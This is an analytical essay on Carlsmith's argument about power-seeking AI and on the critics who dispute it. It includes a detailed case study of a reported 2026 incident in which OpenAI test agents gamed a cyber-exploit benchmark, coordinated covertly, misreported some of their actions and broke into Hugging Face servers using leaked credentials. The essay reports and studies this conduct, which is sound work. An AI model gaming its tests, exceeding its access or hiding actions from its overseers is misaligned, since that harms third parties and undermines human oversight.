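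The systems in the first premise outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They plan using a model of the world that is good enough for them to predict what would happen if they had more computing power or stopped people from switching them off. A thermostat doesn't plan at all, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but models only the board.

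The third premise rests on how hard it is to give a system the aim its designers intend. When developers rewarded a program for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, it drove in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a reward that captures exactly what the designers want can produce a different aim. Carlsmith imagines a program that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to look for the arrow rather than the exit, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

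A further argument is needed to show that a system with a wrong aim would seek power. Suppose a system that runs an electricity grid supplies only town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This is harmful, but the operators can step in. The system becomes much more dangerous if it also resists the operators, or breaks into other computers to improve its calculations. Carlsmith expects capable planners to do such things by default, because money, access and staying switched on help with almost any aim. He calls this *instrumental convergence* and says it is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. His evidence includes a simulated game of hide and seek at OpenAI, in which programs learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps although the developers rewarded them only for hiding and finding.

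### One name for many techniques

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, even as they argue about it. She borrows Helen Verran's term for such processes, a "hardening of the categories". In passages that Downes quotes on his website, Suchman describes "AI" as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback. The label sounds specific but is vague enough to suggest much more. Journalists, policymakers and members of the public who are unsure what it means assume that somebody else knows. Suchman thinks this vagueness benefits the people who promote the technology.

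Suchman then argues that people who debate whether AI will save or destroy us, critics included, take for granted that AI is a thing that acts. The more settled that thing appears, the easier it is to raise money for the techniques called AI. A warning about AI can therefore help sustain AI, unless the critic also breaks up the category. Suchman wants people to ask where particular techniques are used and what they do there. She does not deny that the techniques exist or that they are spreading.

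Others have made similar complaints. Bender (2026) says that the marketing pitch includes putting one name on translation software, recommendation systems, face-matching programs, text generators, and systems that supposedly recognise a criminal from a picture. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) treats AI as a political concept and examines how influential technology commentators use it in public to mobilise people.

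Suchman's worry goes back to her question about who grants activity to an actant. Someone who warns that AI will seize power only attributes an action to it, but the attribution can lead people to assign real tasks to machines. If the warning persuades an investor that AI is powerful, and the investor pays for more agents, people will give those agents work to do.

The objection does little to weaken Carlsmith's first premise, because he does not treat AI as one thing. He picks out systems with the properties he lists, says that AlphaGo and self-driving cars lack at least one of them, and expects many other kinds of system to exist alongside the dangerous ones. The objection applies more strongly to the evidence people give for the premises. The boat-racing program and the players of hide and seek learned simple games, and an office assistant built on a language model is very different software.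 Evidence from the games applies to the assistant only if both share whatever caused the misbehavior. Carlsmith does name a shared cause, which is that developers reward something easier to measure than what they want. Merely saying that "AI" has misbehaved before does not identify one. The objection therefore calls for restating the argument in terms of particular kinds of system, which Carlsmith had largely done two years before Suchman's essay.

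Sceptics need the same correction, because "AI cannot create" is no more precise than "AI will take over". Suchman's own definition also fits poorly with her earlier work, in which she argued that a configuration gives its members capacities they would not have separately. The definition describes how developers make a model and leaves out what others attach to it. On her earlier view, knowing that a model extracts correlations is very little help in predicting what it can do with a web browser, a password and a few hours.

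### Who gains from the warning?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the technology industry, developed the complaint about promoters at length in 2025. Its main target is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a loose name for systems that match or surpass people across most kinds of intellectual work. Companies keep announcing that AGI is close. AI Now argues that because nobody can say exactly what AGI is or what it will be unable to do, the prospect of it becomes "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance of doing it.

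AI Now thinks that warnings of existential risk have much the same effect as the promises. In its view, the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage the idea of a race with China, draw attention to the products they warn against, and reduce political debate to a choice between going faster and slowing down.

Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. AI Now dismissed FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as a test of a very narrow ability. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the test's hardest tier saturated after a model solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. AI Now would still be right that answering closed questions is a poor guide to whether a system will cure cancer, but it would be harder to maintain that the industry's claims of progress were mostly marketing.

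AI Now's argument about existential risk concerns who benefits from the warnings. It refutes none of Carlsmith's six premises, because a warning can benefit the people who give it and still be true. The argument is still a reason to discount what companies say about their own systems, which matters most for the first premise, where people often rely on forecasts by those who build the technology. It also lends some support to the second premise, because if frightening stories about AI attract investment, the incentives to build dangerous systems are even stronger than Carlsmith supposed.

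It is doubtful that the stories attract investment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test step by step the related claim that existential risk distracts from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. They add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. They concede that some distraction is possible, since work on present harms, such as removing bias from training data, might not reduce existential risk. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023, so the question of who benefits applies to this paper too.

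Both sides cite California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Critics use it to show that talk of extinction has reached legislators. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. Both points are accurate, and together they suggest that the warnings had some influence. But they fit badly with the idea that the warnings served the industry, since the industry's interests were among the reasons for the veto.

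### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, ask what academic writers assume when they describe AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared sheet of questions.

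Bareis and colleagues report that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with human beings, as a rival that beats them at chess or Go and will eventually beat them at everything. A considerable proportion claim that humans will lose control of AI when it becomes conscious or sentient. One paper supposes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that these papers treat machine consciousness as a matter of time, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about whether more computation could ever produce it.

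Probabilities are also very common in the papers, and Bareis and colleagues think they make guesses look precise and give the papers' authors the standing of experts. Hardly any of the papers mention what AI development depends on, such as chips, server farms, investment or politics. The exceptions include the philosopher David Thorstad and the writer Leggett. Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence will run into physical limits and diminishing returns to research. Leggett says that we already have an uncontrolled superintelligence, a corporate market machine whose only goal is a return on capital.

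The review is a useful guide to bad habits, but it describes its findings with phrases like "many papers" and "almost no contribution" without saying how many of the 81 papers fit each description. A reader cannot tell whether consciousness appears in twenty papers or fifty. Its search ended before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 were in use. Bareis and colleagues also searched only indexed scholarly work, which left out most of the places where people developed the argument. They acknowledge that the databases do not contain every view in the field, but they are referring to missing critics. The same restriction probably excluded Carlsmith, who published his argument as a foundation's report.

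The review concludes that these futures are "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, rather than plausible trajectories that deserve priority. Its evidence can't support that conclusion, because showing that many authors argue badly for a claim doesn't rule out that someone else has argued for it well.

The complaint about human-like language refutes some versions of the argument. An argument that a machine will resist being switched off because it fears death fails if it gives no reason to think the machine can fear anything. Carlsmith's version does not rely on fear. His grid controller would resist because it cannot send electricity to town A if it is switched off. Bareis and colleagues themselves separate papers that define AI by inner states from those that define it by what it can do, and Carlsmith's first premise belongs with the latter.

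Human-like language still affects Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, though less obviously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that experts who use the language of intention can beg the question, because the words imply the agency in dispute. Carlsmith writes of systems that "try" to do things, and defends this by saying he requires only behaviour close enough to planning for us to predict it on that basis. But a description that works in familiar circumstances may fail in new ones. A regular visitor to La Halle aux Cuirs could predict how the door behaves by saying that the groom wants it shut, but would learn nothing about what happens when the spring freezes. The fourth premise is about circumstances that nobody has yet observed, so the evidence has to show that the planning description holds there too. Carlsmith admits that one can slide between weak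 and strong senses of "planning" here, and lists this among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

The missing social conditions bear on the first, second and fifth premises, and could in principle refute any of them. A long chip shortage or a collapse in investment, for example, might keep the dangerous systems from being built. But Bareis and colleagues show only that authors ignore such conditions, and do not argue that the conditions will prevent anything. Carlsmith does discuss incentives, competition and deployment decisions, but in terms of "relevant actors", without saying who owns the data centres.

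### Whose aims are they?

Suchman has a more direct objection to the premises about power, according to which systems will cause harm because of problems with *their* objectives. She and Weber had argued that an autonomous weapon carries out decisions people made earlier. An actor-network theorist would add that an aim, like any other capacity, belongs to a network of people and things and not to one of its parts.

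Carlsmith can accept much of this. He describes how a company might automate its chief executive's planning. One program proposes plans, another predicts what they would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. None of the four is trying to maximise the company's long-term earnings within the law, but together they plan towards that end. On his account, a system can have an aim that none of its parts has, which is close to what Suchman means by saying that agency is configured.

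Carlsmith's treatment of power is also less individualist than it looks. He mentions Steven Pinker's remark that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Suchman would hardly welcome this remark as support, because it makes ambition a natural property of one sex. Carlsmith answers that whether people seek power depends on how their abilities, aims and circumstances combine. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, for example, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

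So if aims belong to the whole arrangement, the third and fourth premises need to be restated, with "its objectives" replaced by something like "the results that the whole arrangement works towards". This view of aims would refute the premises only if an arrangement's aims could not produce harm that nobody intended. Orlikowski's study of BlackBerry users suggests that they can, since the firm's staff ended up checking their messages every few minutes though nobody had chosen to work that way.

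Carlsmith's first premise requires systems that can plan and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. It does not require them to have grown up in a culture, repair misunderstandings or take on commitments, which critics say machines cannot do. Nor do they have to start their own projects, because Carlsmith counts a system that plans only after somebody has given it a task. Agents that work through tasks of many hours make it difficult to claim that machines cannot plan. Outperforming the best humans is a higher standard, and if machines never meet it, the premise is false.

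Collins's point about socialisation has some force against the fifth premise. In the repeated-game experiment, bots lost their advantage once people knew what they were, and a system that nobody accepts as a colleague may find it hard to win people over. But that would limit only the kinds of power that depend on acceptance, which do not include the access a system gains by obtaining a password.

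### Restating the argument as behaviour

Researchers increasingly describe these risks without saying much about agency. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee a system, and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report defines *misalignment* as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Testers can estimate a propensity by watching what a system does, whether or not it wants anything. The report also allows for "passive" loss of control, in which the systems do nothing to undermine the people in charge.

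*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes it easier to apply these ideas to arrangements, because it defines control for systems that contain other systems, each with its own goals. Two parts that serve the same larger goal can work against each other, and a whole arrangement can inadvertently work towards the wrong goal. An intervention can also fail because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place. During anaesthesia, for example, a bag of fluid helps a patient whose blood pressure is falling only if somebody attaches it soon enough.

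With these resources, the middle of Carlsmith's argument can be put as follows:

- People can build arrangements of models, tools and permissions that keep producing a certain kind of result in many different circumstances, and they have strong reasons to do so.
- In circumstances that the tests did not cover, some of these arrangements will work towards results that nobody intended.
- Gaining access, or preventing a shutdown, will sometimes help to produce those results, and the arrangement will then do it.
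- People will fail to correct enough of these arrangements in time.

This restatement contains no reference to consciousness, intentions, a self or AI. The argument depends only on behaviour that is stable enough to continue in new circumstances and that resists correction. A computer virus is a simple example, since it has no desires but copies itself faster than people can remove it. The restatement still has to include some planning, though, because a virus has only the methods its author gave it, whereas the danger Carlsmith has in mind comes from arrangements that can find new ones.

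Carlsmith identified a drawback of this restatement in a footnote when he tried something similar. Saying that a system has an aim and can plan gives us a reason to expect it to seek power in a situation it has never met. If we say only that it has reliably produced a certain result, we need a separate reason to expect the same behaviour there. Developers will also have trained the system not to seek power wherever they could see it doing so, which weakens the case further. For this reason, Carlsmith preferred to keep planning and objectives in the argument. The behavioural version is therefore harder to dismiss as anthropomorphic but depends more on evidence. Episodes such as the attack on Hugging Face are important evidence for it because they show what agents do where nobody planned to test them.

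Some research on AI risk also reintroduces human-like language. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into three factors that researchers can measure separately: a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The division comes partly from criminological theories in which harmful conduct arises when motivation and capability combine with an absence of effective control. It is a sensible way to organise tests because it shows which factor makes a particular model dangerous. But the word "motive" encourages readers to picture a human suspect. Here it refers to whether a model pursues objectives that diverge from what people intended, and "tendency" could express that without the human comparison.

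### Does the danger then lie with the builders?

Critics have a good answer to the restatement. If the danger lies in an arrangement of models, tools and permissions, then somebody chose the tools and granted the permissions. The supposed loss of human control is then a set of decisions by a company, and the sensible response is to regulate the company. Suchman asks for this shift of attention when she says people should look at where the techniques are and whom they affect.

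The shift exposes a boundary that Carlsmith drew in another footnote, where he counts corporations and nations as "human" because people make up a central part of them. Leggett's market machine would therefore not count as a risk from AI, however much harm it did. But as a company hands more of its work to software, it will at some point stop counting as human under this definition. In Barad's terms, the definition is a cut that determines whether the danger is human or artificial, and Carlsmith made it before the analysis began.

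He also offers a reasonable way to decide where it should fall. He says it may make no difference whether a person or a program performs a task if the person doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole arrangement does. A clerk who approves every request within two seconds adds nothing to human control, even though his name is on the form, while an engineer who reads the requests and sometimes refuses them adds a good deal. We can tell which of them an arrangement contains by checking how often a refusal changes what happens next.

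Swoboda and colleagues consider a stronger form of the critics' answer, which they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor foresight. We already have reason to reduce those failings, so we need not spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. They reply that a defender of the argument can always find a failing if she traces the decisions back far enough. The claim that human failings cause every technological harm then becomes trivially true and gives no practical guidance. To make it useful, she would have to specify which failings matter, which would probably require studying the takeover scenarios.

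This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop thinking about such scenarios, but it is weaker against Suchman, who can point to particular decisions, such as those behind the Medicare break-in.

A related argument is that people will have many chances to stop dangerous AI. They can decline to build dangerous systems, keep them away from weapons, withhold energy and chips, or switch them off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that such checkpoints exist before anyone builds a superintelligence, but doubt that later ones would help. A superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning, so it would probably find a way round them. Bareis and colleagues would recognise this as reasoning inside a closed world. Something defined as better than us at nearly everything will outwit us in any story we tell about it, but the definition is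 no evidence that anyone can build it or that it could do without power stations. Carlsmith's argument is less exposed to this objection, because it does not require superintelligence and he treats people's failure to correct dangerous systems as a separate premise that may be false.

The critics' answer therefore changes who has to act, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. It would refute the fifth premise if the people who build these arrangements could always change them and be relied on to do so. Carlsmith's second premise gives a reason to doubt that they will, since a company that withholds access from its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. The critics have little ground to reject that premise, because AI Now's own complaint is that companies have powerful reasons to keep building.

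Identifying who built a system does not establish that they will always be able to change it. As long as a company can halt its agents, a regulator can reduce the danger by putting pressure on the company. If the company loses that ability, a court can still hold it responsible and fine it, but the fine will not stop the agents.

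## Do the asymmetry arguments sharpen the case for autonomous AI risk?

Nobody expects a fine to change an AI agent's behavior the way it changes a company's. Critics usually mention this difference when they discuss who should answer for the damage a machine does, but it could also be a reason to expect more damage. Suchman did not use her asymmetries to argue that autonomous AI is dangerous. Anyone who wants to make that argument has to combine claims from different writers.

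### What punishment cannot reach

In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) says that AI agents have a "foundational incapacity for accountability". He is mostly concerned with errors that build up unnoticed until they hurt someone, such as a retiree who wrongly loses her benefits. He concludes that safety frameworks should centre on design decisions rather than on a model's intelligence.

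He does not go on to ask what accountability does before anything has gone wrong. A bookkeeper who has all the passwords to her firm's bank account could empty it. Her employer relies on her honesty, but also on her fear of prison and of shame in front of her colleagues. An AI agent given the same passwords has the same access, but nothing to fear or be ashamed of. Access that is safe to give a person may therefore be unsafe to give a machine, even if the machine is no more capable and has no worse intentions.

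Developers could reply that training does penalise models, by lowering the score of bad behaviour until it becomes rare. But training works in advance, and only on behaviour that resembles something the developers thought to penalise, whereas the bookkeeper can fear the consequences of a fraud nobody has tried. Still, a thoroughly honest bookkeeper doesn't need that fear, and a well-trained agent might not either. So the argument shows that agents lack a safeguard people rely on, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous.

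### Control that people hand over

Worries about giving software more autonomy predate the current products. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues listed four features that make a system more agentic: its instructions leave much unspecified, it affects the world directly, it pursues goals, and it plans over the long term. They insisted that recognising agency in software does not shift responsibility away from people.

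*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) turned this worry into a scale based on who controls how a program runs.

| Type of system | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses which path the program takes | How each function works |
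| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its settings | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses each step and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that developers should stop short of the last row. When a model only produces text, a mistake results in a wrong answer, but in a multi-step agent the next step builds on that mistake. They reached their conclusion by collecting what companies, researchers, industry surveys and journalists had said about agents, and sorting the claims by the values at stake. They did not measure harm, so they explain why risk should rise with autonomy but not how steeply. An agent that needs less guidance can also be more helpful.

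In this argument, the danger comes from what people let a system control, which is consistent with Suchman's position. The argument does not depend on machines having agency in any deep sense. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they do, because AI agents are not known to have the kind of beliefs and desires that philosophers usually require for agency.

The last row of the table is ambiguous, though. It counts any model that writes and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary programming assistants. Elsewhere the paper says that such a system does this "beyond predefined constraints". On that second definition, whether a system is fully autonomous depends both on what people permit and on whether the constraints hold.

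### The attack on Hugging Face

Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in closed environments without internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks.

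The agents could fetch software packages from a shared service, and on 8 July some of them began using it to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

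Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues to how it worked. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and copy some of its private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind it.

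OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted the flags on the first night and received full marks.

### The agents did it

This is the obvious description, and mostly the one OpenAI gives. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed".

It highlights how much the agents did that a burglar's tools do not. They divided the work and adjusted their plans. One agent handed its notes to a successor with more time left, which then sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents' written reasoning also shows that they considered the attack to be outside their task. One of them noted this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack, and decided to continue. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack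 was growing, more than 90 per cent joined in and a few refused. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to do so.

The agents responded strongly to some penalties. They went to extraordinary lengths to avoid being disqualified by a scorer that existed only in their reading of a paper. Agents whose records already showed the flag were easier to recruit for experiments that might end their own runs, since they had little left to lose. A low score affected the agents by pushing them towards concealment, but the sanctions that restrain a bookkeeper had no visible effect. This is worse than indifference to all penalties, because people who see an agent respond to one penalty may assume that it will respond to others.

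Agents also answered to each other. They apologised to the board for false alarms and often waited when another agent asked them to hold off. This resembled Brandom's scorekeeping, but the people whose servers were at stake had no part in it.

Attributing the attack to the agents leaves out a large part of the explanation, because a model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions around it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the same model ran inside the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. These are the company's own figures, and it describes some of the experiments as preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is also less comforting when tens of thousands of agents run at once and a single agent can start a message board. If the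 agents are held responsible, the remedy is to change them, and OpenAI is now training models to report broken tasks, stop safely, and distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These aims are sensible, but they address only part of the explanation.

The scope of the independent investigation also favours this description. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about the agents. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the company's response were out of scope. In Barad's terms, the agreement made a cut that put the agents on the side to be examined. Wijk and colleagues admit that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

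### A network did it

An actor-network theorist would probably start with the package service. It did not separate its users, so each agent could see traces of the others' requests, and it kept messages after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. She would then follow the connections to the people who had left their credentials online, to the researchers who had unknowingly published impossible tasks, and to another company's test application, which the agents took over and used as a base. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached some of the group's results alone.

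Of the three descriptions, this one best tracks how a skill moves. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service to ask whether any other agent had it. Others found the notes and added their own. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the notes. But the model that drove the attack had been in training while this earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. When agents running on this model met the rebuilt service, they set up a new board by a different method. Latour's drivers absorb the car manual until they no longer need it. Part of the practice seems to have passed from the service into the model in a similar way, so it survived the deletion of the notes.

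The practical advice is to break connections in several independent places so that one failure does not open everything. OpenAI's plans for its research systems follow this advice closely.

But, as with the Medicare portal, no one can tell from a network description whom to ask. A Hugging Face user who carelessly published a password and the OpenAI staff who restarted the tests both contributed to the attack, but only the staff were in charge of the agents.

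### People made decisions

Suchman's approach would describe an arrangement in which particular people made choices they could have made differently. Most of the evidence for this description comes from OpenAI's own report.

| When in 2026 | What people at OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Gave many supposedly separate agents the same credentials for the package service | Agents could leave each other notes without breaking in |
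| Late May | Noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled July's security incident did not know how important this was |
| 27 June | Traced an alert to the tests and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop | Agents went on using the service until it failed on 4 July |
| 5 to 7 July | Repaired the service and restarted the tests | A new message board appeared on 8 July |
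| During the July tests | Did not run the monitors that read models' reasoning | Nobody at OpenAI connected the agents with the attack until 20 July |

This description is useful because somebody can be asked about each row, and because it leads to specific remedies. On 27 June, staff knew of suspicious activity and let it continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

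Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs. As in the Medicare case, describing agents as the ones that acted did not stop people from asking what their maker had done.

This list benefits from hindsight, since it leaves out all the alerts that came to nothing. It also makes it easy to repeat the mistake Elish warned about by blaming the person closest to the event, in this case the one who advised against stopping the run on 27 June. If that person had not heard what another team saw in May, it is more useful to ask why nobody had passed it on.

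### Coordination that nobody chose

The agents' coordination is the hardest part of the incident to explain under this third description. People decided to share credentials and restart tests, but nobody at OpenAI decided that agents working on separate tasks should form a group.

OpenAI traces the coordination to a different kind of decision. It trains some models to hand parts of a task to other agents through a dedicated tool, and it believes the habit spread beyond that tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found somewhere else to leave notes, and rewards reinforced this cooperation, which no one had asked for.

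The first week of July offers something close to an experiment on whether the coordination resulted from human decisions. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and, by rebuilding the service, erased the old messages. Reversing the decision to share credentials made little difference. The coordination returned within about a day of the restart, because the agents could communicate through the service in other ways and had apparently learned to look for them.

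Even less of what the agents built next was planned. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, a few hours apart. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, so software was assigning tasks to software on a large scale. The end of the attack was also partly unplanned. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. The investigators think some outside process killed them, but do not know which.

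A defender of the third description can answer that it never required people to choose every result. People chose the conditions, and they could stop the run. The best evidence for this answer again comes from 27 June. By then responders had found the message board, and whether it kept operating depended on their advice. So leaving the coordination alone in June was a person's decision, even though nobody had decided on it in May.

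This is a good answer about responsibility, but as an explanation it is incomplete without the other descriptions. We can't tell which human decision would have changed the outcome without knowing what the agents had learned and what the service allowed. "An arrangement with identifiable human decisions" should therefore also include tendencies that people produced without deciding on them.

### Readable and unread

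Suchman's copier could not repair misunderstandings because it had so little evidence of what its users were doing. Similarly, people who oversee an AI agent can correct it only if they can follow what it is doing and it can find out what they want. Applying Suchman's point about repair to the July attack is an inference, though the records support it rather well.

On the human side, the problem at first was that nobody was reading the agents' reasoning. The agents wrote it out, often in very plain terms, and made no apparent attempt to disguise it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this case. An alert is also not enough by itself, since staff received one on 27 June and did not see what it meant.

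After the attack, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' runs to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. So they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the assistants had lied to them. About 7 per cent of the records also contained actions that agents had deliberately misreported. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

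The agents were in an even worse position than the pair at the copier. They had already obtained an answer that would pass but judged it insufficient, which Suchman would call a false alarm. Like the pair, the agents could consult each other, but doing so spread the mistake. No one in the conversation knew how OpenAI scored the test. One agent that considered reporting a security breach wrote that there was no user to tell.

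Correcting the agents' mistake would not have been enough. If OpenAI had told them that it did not check how they got the flags, they would presumably have handed in the flags they had worked out by cheating. Hugging Face would have been spared, but the test results would have been worthless. The agents also needed a way to report that a task was impossible and a reason to expect that doing so would count in their favour.

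The copier's users lost some time and paper. The agents' misunderstanding lasted for days, while the agents had access to the internet and hundreds of collaborators. The harm from a failure of repair depends on what each side can do before anyone notices it. Suchman had no reason to stress this in the 1980s, but it is the clearest way her asymmetry strengthens the case for autonomous AI risk.

### Disaster without an agent

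Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that plan, but people could do the planning instead. Suppose an intelligence service has a system that is very good at breaking into networks and influencing opinion but never chooses a target. Officers make the plans, decide when to hide, and use what the system obtains to seize more power. If they succeed permanently, nearly everyone else has lost power just as surely as in Carlsmith's scenario. Stuxnet, a program with no aims of its own that people used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a modest precedent. Since this kind of disaster doesn't require a machine that can plan, it could also come sooner.

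On the view that agency is configured, the officers and the system together do plan, so they form a larger agent. But the two scenarios still differ for anyone trying to prevent them. The officers have to communicate, which leaves traces, and they can direct only so many operations at a time. They also know they can go to prison, so the sanctions that had no visible effect on OpenAI's agents have some chance of working on the officers.

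Serious harm doesn't require anyone to intend it, either. Salvaggio imagines a small town that uses AI-written code to schedule its rubbish collection, and finds that the program sends residents' requests to a spreadsheet it deletes every night. Nobody in this story is seeking power. A government that handled disability claims in the same way could ruin thousands of lives before it found the fault. That would be a disaster, but it is hard to see how it would become an existential one unless people lost the ability to repair the program.

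These cases limit what we can conclude from any asymmetry between people and machines. Even if someone proved that AI systems are not agents, the officers would be just as dangerous.

### Does asymmetry predict anything?

The most damaging objection is that we can use asymmetry to decide who should answer for a system, but not to predict what the system will do. OpenAI, rather than the agents, owed Hugging Face an explanation. That would have been true of any damage the agents caused, large or small, and it gave nobody a reason to expect an attack in July.

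An engineer could discover and act on the facts that do help with prediction without any opinion about whether machines can be accountable. OpenAI found, for example, that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, although these made up only 22 per cent of the test. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

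The objection succeeds against the argument about accountability. It has less force against the claim that danger depends on the arrangement, because that claim yields the prediction that a model's behaviour should change if people change only its surroundings. OpenAI's hundredfold difference fits this prediction. But one cannot tell from the claim which change will matter, and the failed repair of early July shows how easy it is to pick the wrong one.

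The other two arguments could also yield testable predictions. If failures of repair are as important as the July attack suggests, agents with a working channel for reporting impossible tasks should go out of bounds less often than agents without one. If the usual sanctions do not reach agents, telling them that an action would get their developer prosecuted should restrain them less than telling them that it would make them fail the task. Researchers could run both experiments with existing models, preferably on an isolated network.
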